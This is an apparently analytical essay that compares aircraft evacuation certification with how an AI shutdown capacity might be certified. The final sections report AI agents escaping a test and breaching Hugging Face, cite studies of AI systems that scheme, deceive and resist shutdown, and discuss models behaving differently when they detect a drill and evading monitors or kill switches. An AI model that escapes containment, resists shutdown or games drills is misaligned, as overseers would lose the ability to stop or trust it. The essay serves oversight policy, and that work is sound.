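A collision at Los Angeles in 1991 shows how little time there can be. After a USAir Boeing 737 hit a smaller airplane on the runway, no passengers on the 737 died on impact, but 19 died of smoke inhalation and one of burns. Ten of the 20 died in line for the right overwing exit. According to the NTSB's *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Airplanes* (2000), a passenger's delay in opening the exit and a scuffle between two others held up the evacuation by several seconds.

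### What held people up

Emirates Flight 521, a Boeing 777-300, came down on the runway at Dubai on August 3, 2016, with its landing gear retracted, after the crew tried to abandon the landing and climb away. It slid for about 800 meters, lost its right engine and caught fire. Aerossurance's *Emirates B777 A6-EMW* quotes the official finding that everyone got out in about 6 minutes 40 seconds except the captain and the senior flight attendant, who left later.

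FlightGlobal reported that the crew had problems at all ten exits and that wind badly affected the slides on the left side. According to Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2020), people could use only one slide at the front and two at the back for most of the evacuation, with thick smoke in the cabin between them. The investigators also concluded that passengers who took their bags prolonged the evacuation.

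In a demonstration, the same type of airplane would have had five usable exits, one from each pair. Manufacturers must test separately whether the slides can cope with 25-knot winds. No certification test combines wind, smoke, lost exits and luggage, as the Dubai evacuation did.

Japan Airlines Flight 516, an Airbus A350, hit a coast guard airplane just after landing at Tokyo's Haneda Airport on January 2, 2024. Five of the six people on the coast guard airplane died, but all 379 aboard the A350 escaped, as Airways reported. The A350 landed at about 5:47 p.m. and the last person left it at 6:05, according to NHK World-Japan (2024). News reports often call this an 18-minute evacuation, but the 18 minutes include the time the burning airplane took to travel a kilometer before it stopped.

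Real emergencies also include a long delay in communication. AeroInside's *JAL A359 at Tokyo on Jan 2nd 2024* reports that the pilots did not know the airplane was on fire until the flight attendants told them. The evacuation signal and the public-address system had failed, so the captain gave the order by voice. The pilots then worked through the engine-shutdown checklist, but the right engine kept running. Farther back, smoke was rising from gaps beside the floor, and the attendants could not reach one another by intercom. FlightGlobal took these details from the Japanese investigators.

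Fire had already reached five of the six exits behind the front pair, so most people left through the two front doors. At 100 people a minute through each door, roughly the rate in the A380 demonstration, all 379 could have got out that way in less than two minutes. Losing the other exits mattered because people had to go through a smoky cabin to reach the front, but the capacity of the remaining doors explains only a small part of the 18 minutes.

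The seven accidents had several causes of delay in common.

| Cause of delay | Flights | Does a full-scale demonstration include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable exits | Emirates 521, Japan Airlines 516 | Partly: one exit of each pair stays shut, but never both |
| Engine still running | American 383, British Airways 2276, Japan Airlines 516 | No |
| Poor or failed communication | American 383, British Airways 2276, Delta 1086, Dynamic 405, Japan Airlines 516 | No: the lights go out and everyone starts |
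| Passengers taking or trying to take bags | American 383, Delta 1086, Dynamic 405, US Airways 1549, Emirates 521 | No: bags lie in the aisles, but nobody collects one |
| Inattention to the safety briefing | Dynamic 405, US Airways 1549 | No: volunteers know that an evacuation is coming |
| Phone use | Delta 1086 | No |

Communication problems and luggage each appear in five of the seven accidents, but they need different remedies. A more realistic 90-second test could include luggage, but it would still begin after the decision to evacuate. Shortening the time before that decision depends on equipment, checklists and training.

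### Larger samples of evacuations

Accidents with published evacuation times are not typical, because investigators write most about the most serious events. The NTSB's 2000 study was the first to select evacuations as they happened. Earlier researchers studied past accidents using whatever information the original investigators had collected, and many left out evacuations that went well.

The NTSB investigated 46 evacuations between September 1997 and June 1999, involving 2,651 passengers and 18 types of aircraft. Its staff surveyed passengers, flight attendants, pilots and fire crews. Forty-two evacuations occurred in one 16-month period, about one every 11 days. The study led to 20 new safety recommendations to the FAA.

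The evacuations averaged only 58 passengers, and some involved small commuter aircraft such as the Beech 1900, which has too few seats for the 90-second rule to apply. The study is therefore better evidence about evacuations in general than about the airplanes the rule covers.

In a 1992 investigation of flight attendant training, the NTSB found that many airlines did not hold evacuation drills in their recurrent training and that no rule required them to. The attendants in the A380 demonstration had 14 hours of training for it. If attendants on ordinary flights have had less recent practice, a demonstration will tend to show better crew performance than passengers can expect.

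The rulemaking committee that met from October 2019 to May 2020 had a larger sample but poorer records. It identified more than 290 evacuations over ten years, and the FAA (2022) summarized its findings for Congress:

- In about 25 percent of the evacuations, damaged or missing landing gear had left the airplane at an unusual angle. A demonstration airplane stands level.
- About 16 percent involved the small Type III overwing exits. People who removed a hatch did not put it in a consistent place, and it could end up in the way of others.
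- Up to eight evacuations began with at least one engine running.
- In 18 cases, airlines used the slides to empty the airplane without any great urgency. A long evacuation time in such a case may have been a deliberate choice.

Nobody in the United States died in an evacuation during those ten years. This is the best available evidence that people can usually get out of airliners certified under the current rules in time, although slower-burning cabin materials and the rarity of severe fires partly explain the record.

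The committee's list is probably incomplete. The FAA used it to estimate that about 30 evacuations occur worldwide each year, but an NTSB study had found about the same rate two decades earlier, when there was less air traffic. Evacuations may have become rarer, or the two groups may have counted different kinds of events. The committee had only press reports for many of its cases, and it found little information about events that did not qualify as accidents.

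This also weakens some of its negative findings, which mean very little where nobody recorded who was aboard or what they did. The committee did not identify passengers' age, disabilities, or phones and other electronic devices as a problem in any of the events, but the Inspector General's auditors listed phone use among the factors in the Delta accident.

In one of its 27 recommendations, which dealt directly with the 90-second test, the committee asked the FAA to ensure that flight attendants in a manufacturer's demonstration use procedures that would also work in foreseeable emergencies. Otherwise a crew could pass with methods that work in a hangar with a known pattern of exits but would fail in an accident. The FAA took no action, saying its approval process already covered this.

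The FAA listed 12 of the 27 recommendations as not resulting in action, in several cases because related work was under way. It made 12 recommendations of its own, on subjects such as crew communication, emergency lighting and slides near a running engine. None of these would directly change the conditions of the 90-second test. The closest is a plan to periodically review the standards that depend on people's size, such as the width of aisles and exits.

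### Competing for the exits

Volunteers in a demonstration share the goal of emptying the airplane quickly. Muir and Marrison (1990) argued in *Human Factors in Cabin Safety* that passengers in a burning cabin may instead compete to save themselves and their families, and that this could explain why people block aisles and exits in some accidents but not in others.

Researchers at the Cranfield Institute of Technology in England could not frighten volunteers, so they paid them to compete. About 55 people a day boarded a parked Trident airliner, heard a recording of an aborted takeoff, and evacuated when the captain told them to. Each person received £10 for four evacuations, and the first half to get out each time earned another £5 each. Volunteers left by ramps, not slides, so the height of a slide did not make them hesitate.

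The purpose was to compare cabin layouts. The researchers tested gaps of 20, 24, 30 and 36 inches between the galley units that passengers had to pass on the way to a main door, and a layout with one galley removed. They also tested five seating layouts beside an overwing exit. They planned eight evacuations for each of the ten layouts, but bad weather prevented the last one, so they ran 79.

The researchers had to stop four of the trials. In three, so many people tried to get through an exit at once that some became stuck. In the fourth, volunteers pushed someone through the galley gap, and the person fell and was in danger of being trampled. None of the more than 1,100 participants was seriously injured.

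The formula manufacturers use in an analysis assumes that people go through a door at a steady rate, and in demonstrations they usually do. At Cranfield, greater pressure at the exit sometimes stopped the flow. Two cabins with the same evacuation time in an orderly test could therefore perform very differently when people push.

The volunteers competed for a £5 bonus and did not fear for their lives, so the trials cannot show how often exits would jam in a fire. They were also fit and aged 20 to 50, with an average age of 29, and about two-thirds were men. Muir and Marrison thought the problems could only be worse with a real mix of passengers. That is plausible for falls and for people who cannot climb through a small exit, but a cabin of mostly young men competing for money may also push harder than most passengers would.

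Orderly behavior is common in real evacuations too. Muir and Marrison cite a British Airways 747 that emptied calmly after a bomb scare at Los Angeles in 1987. The demonstration is a reasonable model of evacuations like that one, where passengers see no immediate threat.

### Seat spacing and body size

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to set minimum dimensions for airline seats. The agency's Civil Aerospace Medical Institute ran trials from November 2019 to January 2020 to find out whether tight seating slows an evacuation. Its researchers expected it would not. Passengers spend more time waiting in the aisle and at the door than getting out of their row, so a few extra seconds in the row should not change the total evacuation time. Manufacturers can use flow rates from other cabins for the same reason.

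The institute recruited 775 people, measured them and had them try seats with different amounts of space. Seat pitch is the distance from a point on one seat to the same point on the seat in front. About 8 percent of participants said they could not sit at a pitch of 26 inches, so the researchers left that pitch out of the evacuation trials. The trials compared pitches of 28, 32 and 34 inches, with seats 16 or 18 inches wide.

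Seat size did not affect the time needed to empty the cabin, although larger people tended to get out more slowly. The researchers concluded that current seating should not impede the evacuation of 99 percent of the US population.

The institute later asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the work. Their *Peer Review of the Federal Aviation Administration's Study* (2025) found that the design and results did not support the 99 percent conclusion. The main criticism was that the researchers had tried to recruit a group that resembled the general public, instead of varying the number of large passengers and where they sat. They therefore tested the effect of seat size on an average group, but a particular flight may have many more large people than average, and they may all sit in the same part of the cabin.

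The reviewers suggested trials with a group of larger people, which would have been a harder test of the researchers' expectation. The line in the aisle can keep moving if one large passenger takes five extra seconds to leave a row, but it may break up if passengers in several neighboring rows do. Time lost to a gap at the door can't be made up later.

For safety reasons, the trials also excluded children, people over 60 and people with physical limitations. The reviewers accepted these exclusions but thought the institute could have done more to avoid having participants who were younger than the population. The FAA had already told Congress that the results were useful but "not necessarily definitive" for everyone. The FAA's request for comments on seat size drew more than 26,000 responses, according to WRVO (2024).

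### The demand for a more realistic test

Critics want the FAA to test evacuations with the passengers and luggage found on real flights, and senators introduced the Emergency Vacating of Aircraft Cabin (EVAC) bill to require this. The bill calls for simulations that include carry-on bags and a wider range of ages and physical abilities, according to Flying's *Senators Call Part 121 Aircraft Evacuation Standards ‘Unrealistic’*. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' union president, supported changing the standards, saying, "We don't need the first test on this to be an active emergency."

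Three evacuations in 2025 added to the pressure. Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote to the FAA asking how long each had taken, how many people had carried bags, and how many were children, older people or people with disabilities (Senator Duckworth's office, 2025). In one of them, 179 people left an American Airlines 737 MAX 8 at Denver in July. One passenger estimated that it took 10 to 15 minutes, but the FAA had not published a time for any of the three.

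The FAA answers that the demonstration has to be a repeatable benchmark. Officials told the Inspector General's auditors that real evacuations have too many variables for any test to reproduce safely and reliably, and that smoke could injure volunteers. They also opposed measuring how luggage affects evacuations, because the problem was already known and the research could hurt people. They preferred to study how to persuade passengers to leave their bags behind.

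The safety argument is convincing for smoke and for frail passengers. Requiring volunteers over 60 again would bring back the risk of broken bones that led the FAA to drop that requirement. Researchers could instead time older or disabled people as they move from a seat to a door, at a safe pace and with help nearby, and use the results in a simulation.

The argument is less convincing for luggage. Healthy adults could collect bags in a ramp test, without a drop to the ground. The Cranfield researchers ran a riskier kind of experiment, with a doctor present and an alarm to stop it, and nobody was seriously injured. In 12 of the 40 NTSB reports that the auditors read, crew members described passengers taking or trying to take bags, but the rulemaking committee found no case in which anyone had measured the resulting delay. The FAA has since paid for a computer study of luggage. Its results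 depend on how long people take to retrieve a bag, which a ramp test could measure.

The FAA could keep the present demonstration, so that new airplanes remain comparable with old ones, and add a second trial with luggage and a separate time limit. It could make this trial reasonably repeatable by fixing the number of bags and the instructions about who collects them, much as it fixes the mix of volunteers in the present test. Manufacturers would object to the cost, and the FAA would first need enough results to set a sensible limit.

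In June 2026 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, began a campaign called "Save a Life, Not a Bag" to persuade passengers to leave their bags behind in an evacuation (IATA, 2026). Only 18 percent of people surveyed for the campaign knew about the 90-second benchmark (Corry, 2026). Someone can know to leave a bag behind without knowing that number, so the result is little evidence of what passengers would do. The FAA has also proposed that airlines tell passengers to leave their bags during the safety briefings before takeoff and landing, because some airlines' briefings did not mention it.

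### The study Congress ordered

The EVAC bill became section 365 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. It requires the FAA to study how evacuation standards should account for passengers' age, size, abilities and language skills, as well as luggage, seat size, cabin layout, pets and service animals. The study was due by May 16, 2025.

Duckworth asked for a copy of the study that August. In May 2026, she and Senator Tammy Baldwin wrote in their letter about crew numbers that the study was still not complete, and they requested a status update (Senator Duckworth's office, 2026). The FAA does not appear to have published it since then.

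The FAA plans to survey passengers and cabin crew to get better information about real evacuations. It published a notice of the survey in July 2026, with comments due by September 14, according to PolicyRisk. The FAA wants to ask about injuries, passenger flow, the experience of people with children or disabilities, and why some passengers took their belongings. Investigators do not normally collect this information unless an event qualifies as an accident.

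A survey could help explain why people take bags, but people don't reliably remember how many seconds something took. FAA's *Passenger Evacuation Experience* (2026), which describes the research project behind the survey, lists a budget of $82,329 and an expected completion date of August 2027, more than two years after the deadline for the section 365 study.

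## Could an AI shutdown capacity be certified without a live test?

An AI shutdown capacity is the ability to stop a defined set of AI systems on order while essential services continue. Governments took more interest in it after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A government that requires such a capacity must also decide what counts as proof that it works. Switching off widely used systems to test it could do serious harm, so certification by analysis is appealing.

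Nothing in the main US bill on AI shutdown comes from aviation, and no lawmaker or AI company appears to have proposed applying the aviation conditions to AI. The idea is an inference from the history of aircraft certification.

### One developer's models or a whole society's

A single developer has to stop its own models from running. This takes more than unplugging one machine, because the most capable systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. A developer also cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

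Stopping AI across a society that depends on it is a much larger task. Many developers would have to act at once, and hospitals, banks and power companies would have to keep running without their AI systems. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask for something like a kill switch in their contracts with AI suppliers, and that they also have to work out who controls the AI built into other software they buy. A hospital may not know which model its scheduling program uses, and so could not prepare for a shutdown order that names only the model.

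Suppose a hospital uses one developer's model to sort scans by urgency. If only that developer shuts down its models, the hospital may be able to switch to a competitor's within the hour. If every developer does, doctors have to sort the scans themselves. Showing that one company can stop its models is therefore only a small part of showing that a country could manage without any developer's models.

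The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) also uses "off switch" to mean humanity's ability to shut down AI development. Halting development need not affect the systems a hospital already uses, so it would put much less strain on essential services than shutting those systems down.

### What laws, bills and companies require

As of early December 2026, no US law appears to require an AI developer to demonstrate a shutdown, though a set of recommendations in California calls for such a demonstration.

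The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress on July 23, would require large developers to "maintain a technical capability" to stop their systems from running, cut off users and shut the systems down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that capability, and officials would then check that it had complied. The bill would not require developers to show in advance that the capability worked, though the department could perhaps add a test in its detailed rules, due within 90 days of enactment. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so the rules could bind companies before the standards existed.

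The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned a company that offers them to others at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover a similar breach.

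A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. Containment means keeping a model inside its test environment, and a developer could be good at that but unable to stop a model that had got out.

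California has moved closer to a demonstration. In July 2025, a State Assembly committee amended a safety bill, SB 53, to require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

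The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They call for "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down and would let the state order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut models down in an emergency, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports. The demonstration could be anything from a rehearsal on a spare server to switching off a model in public use. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

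Company policies mainly cover detecting and responding to problems. Axios reports that an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to Goryachev (2026), OpenAI announced on September 2 that it eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage.

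### Earlier demonstrations and similar systems

Aircraft manufacturers can analyze evacuations because they and their competitors have staged them. The Inspector General's auditors counted 43 full-scale demonstrations up to 2017. There is no comparable series of AI shutdowns, and little research to make up for that lack. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing a loss of control over AI but very little on responding to one.

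The nearest thing to a demonstration may have been a real government order. According to the newsletter archivethecontrolstack, in *ARCHIVE #064*, the US government told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to disable its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign users. Anthropic could not disable them selectively, so it disabled them for everyone. If the newsletter is right, the event showed that a developer could shut down two leading models worldwide. It also revealed the sort of fault a demonstration is meant to find, because the developer could not limit the shutdown to the users named in the order.

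Under US aviation law, an analysis can replace a demonstration only if it provides equivalent data. Nobody has yet specified such a demonstration for an AI shutdown. A regulator would first have to define one, much as Appendix J does for aircraft, by stating which systems stop, how much warning people get and which services must keep running.

Data from one AI system may also be a poor guide to the next, because how well a monitor catches misbehavior depends on the model it is watching. The Anthropic monitoring results that Axios describes concern Claude Opus 4.6, and the company has since released more capable models. By contrast, a slide inflates in much the same way on every airplane that uses it, and the FAA can compare the dimensions of two doors. Cutting power to a data center is similarly repeatable, so a measurement from one could reasonably support a claim about another with the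 same equipment.

Hospitals and other services also differ, since one may have kept its paper forms and experienced staff while another has replaced both. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals. Shutdown tests would need a schedule too, since a hospital that could manage without AI in 2026 might not be able to in 2028.

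### Testing the parts

Much of a shutdown could be tested in components, in the way a manufacturer measures a door, a slide and a line of passengers separately. No current bill prescribes the tests below.

| Part | What a component test could measure | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Time until the right person at the company receives it, and whether it identifies the right systems | Confusion when several agencies and companies are involved |
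| Authentication | Whether staff accept a genuine order and reject a forged one | Pressure to act before checking |
| Power-off | Time until the last copy stops running | Copies outside the developer's control |
| Fallback to manual work | How much staff get done without AI, and how many mistakes they make | Competition for backups when every service needs them |

Authentication deserves as much attention as power-off, because someone who could forge an order could shut down a hospital's systems without any other attack.

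An analyst could add up the times for one developer, as in the formula for an exit. Suppose a monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alert, OpenAI's staff use their full 30 minutes to review it, and switching off takes another 15. Only the 30 minutes is a real figure. The total is 55 minutes, more than half of it review. Automating the decision could cut the total to 25 minutes, but the system would then also shut down on false alarms that a person might have caught.

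The chance that a monitor raises an alert matters as much as how quickly it does so. Anthropic ran ten monitoring trials on 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial, caught eight in every trial, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. An observer who watched a single trial of one of those 12 could have concluded either that the monitor worked or that it didn't. A component test is easier to repeat than an evacuation, so a regulator would have little reason to accept a single trial.

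Recovery times for different services should not be added or averaged. The slowest exit determines whether an airplane passes, and similarly, a bank's quick recovery does not make up for a hospital's failure.

Component tests could also miss what happens when everything stops at once. Suppose ten services use the same AI provider and would all switch to the same backup, which has spare capacity for two of them. If each service tests its switch on a different day, all ten pass. In a real shutdown, the backup would have no room for eight of them. The A380's overwing slide had a milder version of this problem when its barrier bent under a crowd from a full cabin.

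### A measurable limit

AI shutdown has no equivalent of the 90-second rule for aircraft evacuation. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order would have to save the model and its records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The bill sets deadlines for other steps, such as 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, but sets no maximum time for the shutdown itself. OpenAI's 30-minute limit is an internal rule for its staff, and it covers the decision to pause, not the time until everything has stopped.

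A regulator could set a time limit for shutting down an AI system without knowing exactly how quickly a dangerous one could do damage. The FAA chose its 90-second evacuation limit because well-equipped airliners of the late 1960s could meet it. A first limit for AI could likewise be based on what competent developers achieve in tests, provided that nobody later mistakes it for a measure of safety.

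One estimate of how much time people might have comes from OpenAI, which says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Thirty minutes is short by comparison. But OpenAI made the estimate by reconstructing an incident whose outcome it already knew, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a prediction, as is a computer model fitted to a past cabin fire. Another incident could also develop faster.

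Certifying a shutdown capacity would require both a maximum time to stop the AI and a minimum time that services can run without it, because a developer could stop every model in ten minutes and still leave a hospital unable to find its patients' records.

### Witnesses and records

An outsider could witness most of these tests. Officials could watch a developer stop a model, time the shutdown and inspect the servers' logs afterward. The AI Kill Switch Act already provides for audits, on-site inspections and forensic review, but only after a company has carried out an order. Extending those powers to rehearsals would be a modest change.

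Outsiders have also found vulnerabilities that a developer had missed. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found several during three weeks of attacking Anthropic's system, and that the company has fixed some of them.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure. According to Lost Coast Outpost, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which can choose whether to keep working with them. California's experts recommend licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them to companies. State assignment would bring AI testing closer to aviation, where manufacturers don't choose who represents the FAA at a demonstration.

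The regulator should keep the records. The FAA left most evacuation test reports with the manufacturers, which made errors in later analyses harder to find. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. This would protect security details useful to an attacker, but it would also prevent outside researchers from finding similar errors. A regulator could publish the shutdown times, the number of trials and the failures without revealing how the shutdown works.

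### The risk to people who never agreed

The best reason to prefer analysis is the harm a live shutdown could do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that as AI becomes part of essential infrastructure, failures of advanced models could disrupt services widely. The warning is about accidental failures, but a deliberate shutdown could interrupt the same services.

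A live shutdown test would expose people to risk without their consent, unlike an evacuation demonstration, whose volunteers have agreed to it. A patient whose diagnosis was delayed by the test might never learn the cause. Past evacuation demonstrations also provide a rough injury rate, but nobody can give a comparable estimate for a national AI shutdown. An ethics board would probably reject a test for that reason alone.

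Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A live test would need answers to all three questions.

Aviation's history offers a reason against relying on analysis. Boeing could cite several demonstrations of similar cabins even for the 787, a completely new airplane. An AI developer that asked for certification by analysis today would have no comparable demonstrations to cite.

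Avoiding a test also does not remove the danger to patients. They would instead find out whether their hospital can cope during a real emergency, when staff have had no warning and the systems cannot simply be switched back on. Lieu, the congressman who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, makes a related point about government: "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He is arguing for preparation in general, but his point also supports testing, because an untried procedure is only slightly better than none.

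Analysis alone is therefore too weak for a first certification, and a live test of a full national shutdown is too dangerous, so the remaining option is to test on a smaller scale.

### Staged tests by service or region

The MD-11's ramp test offers a model for a staged AI shutdown, because it kept the full cabin and the crew but removed the slides. A staged shutdown would likewise keep the real staff doing their usual work while removing the greatest danger.

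Testing could begin in a single hospital department. Managers would choose a quiet period, bring in extra staff and keep the AI running so that a supervisor could consult it if a patient was at risk. Everyone else would work without it for a shift, while observers recorded delays, mistakes and each time the supervisor consulted the AI. If that went well, the next trial could cover the whole hospital, then several hospitals in one region. Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends something similar for cyberattacks, with hospitals preparing to handle mass casualties while their IT systems are impaired.

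Developers could also test a shutdown in stages. The AI Kill Switch Act lists measures short of shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. Its sponsors intend these as responses to an incident, but they would also work as steps in a test. A developer could cut a model's speed by a tenth, then by half, and stop it completely only after users had an alternative.

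Staged tests have a statistical advantage over one national test because there can be many of them. If 20 hospitals chosen at random all kept working safely, the calculation for repeated evacuations would rule out a pass rate below 86 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a pass rate below 95 percent at the same confidence would take 59 passes without a failure. These figures hold only if the hospitals pass or fail independently. In a real shutdown, hospitals that shared a supplier or a backup would not.

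A regional trial is also easier than a real shutdown in some ways. Neighboring regions can take patients, software suppliers can concentrate on one area, and staff know that the AI will be back by evening. The MD-11's limit fell from 90 seconds to 62 to allow for the ramps, and a regulator would need a similar correction here. A hospital that has to last three days in an emergency might need to last four in a test with extra staff. There is no data yet on whether one extra day is the right allowance, and a poor estimate could let a hospital pass when it should fail.

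### Outages as partial evidence

Unplanned outages provide some of the evidence that regulators could not ethically create. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. On November 18, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and other services hard to reach for several hours. Users had no warning, so these outages tested fallbacks more realistically than an announced trial would.

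They were still much easier than an AI shutdown. The Cloudflare failure stopped people from reaching ChatGPT, but the model was intact and would be available again as soon as traffic resumed, so users could often wait. An outage also does not test a shutdown order or its authentication, and while one provider is down, others usually keep working. When two Anthropic models reportedly went off in June 2026, customers could likewise turn to less powerful models or to another company.

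Cloud failures also affect far more than AI. If a clinic had to close during the Amazon outage, it may have closed because it lost access to its patient database, and it might have coped well with losing only its AI.

Accident data on evacuations rarely include reliable times, and outage data will have the same weakness unless someone collects them deliberately. Essential services could record when the AI stopped, when staff began working without it, how large the backlog grew and whether anyone came to harm. The reports required by the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover ordinary outages, because they concern misbehaving AI.

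### Models that recognize a test

The most serious difference from aircraft certification is that an AI model might behave differently when it expects to be watched. Passengers may panic, push or fetch their bags, but they don't try to make an unsafe airplane pass, and slides and doors can't change how they work to affect the result.

The concern has some basis in research. According to Gruetzemacher, recent studies have found AI systems that scheme, deceive and resist shutdown. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published by the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

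A model's resistance to shutdown in an experiment does not prove that it would cooperate in a drill and resist in an emergency, but the possibility makes a successful drill less informative. If a model might cooperate because it thinks the shutdown is a drill, 59 successful drills are weak evidence that it would cooperate in a sixtieth shutdown that is real. Running more drills would reduce the effect of chance but would not solve this problem.

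The FAA faces a limited version of this difficulty when it hides the start signal and the choice of exits from volunteers. Hiding a test from a model that checks for signs of one is harder, and the better the model gets at detecting them, the weaker the evidence a good result provides.

How much the model's beliefs matter depends on the part being tested. They don't affect whether a hospital can work without AI. They also don't affect how long it takes to cut power to a server, as long as the model cannot interfere with the switch or run somewhere else. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In 2024, the think tank Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that would not run without valid authorization. Axios, which describes both, notes that existing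 versions of such chips would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

Analysis based on component tests could eventually become as credible for controls like these as it is for doors and slides. But the aviation method provides no way to determine whether a capable model would evade them.

Ordinary operation could supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's staff must pause an agent if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Even the pauses that prove unnecessary will have interrupted real work, not a staged test. If the company recorded how long each pause took and whether the agent did anything to avoid it, a regulator could compare those records with the results of planned drills. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the drills.
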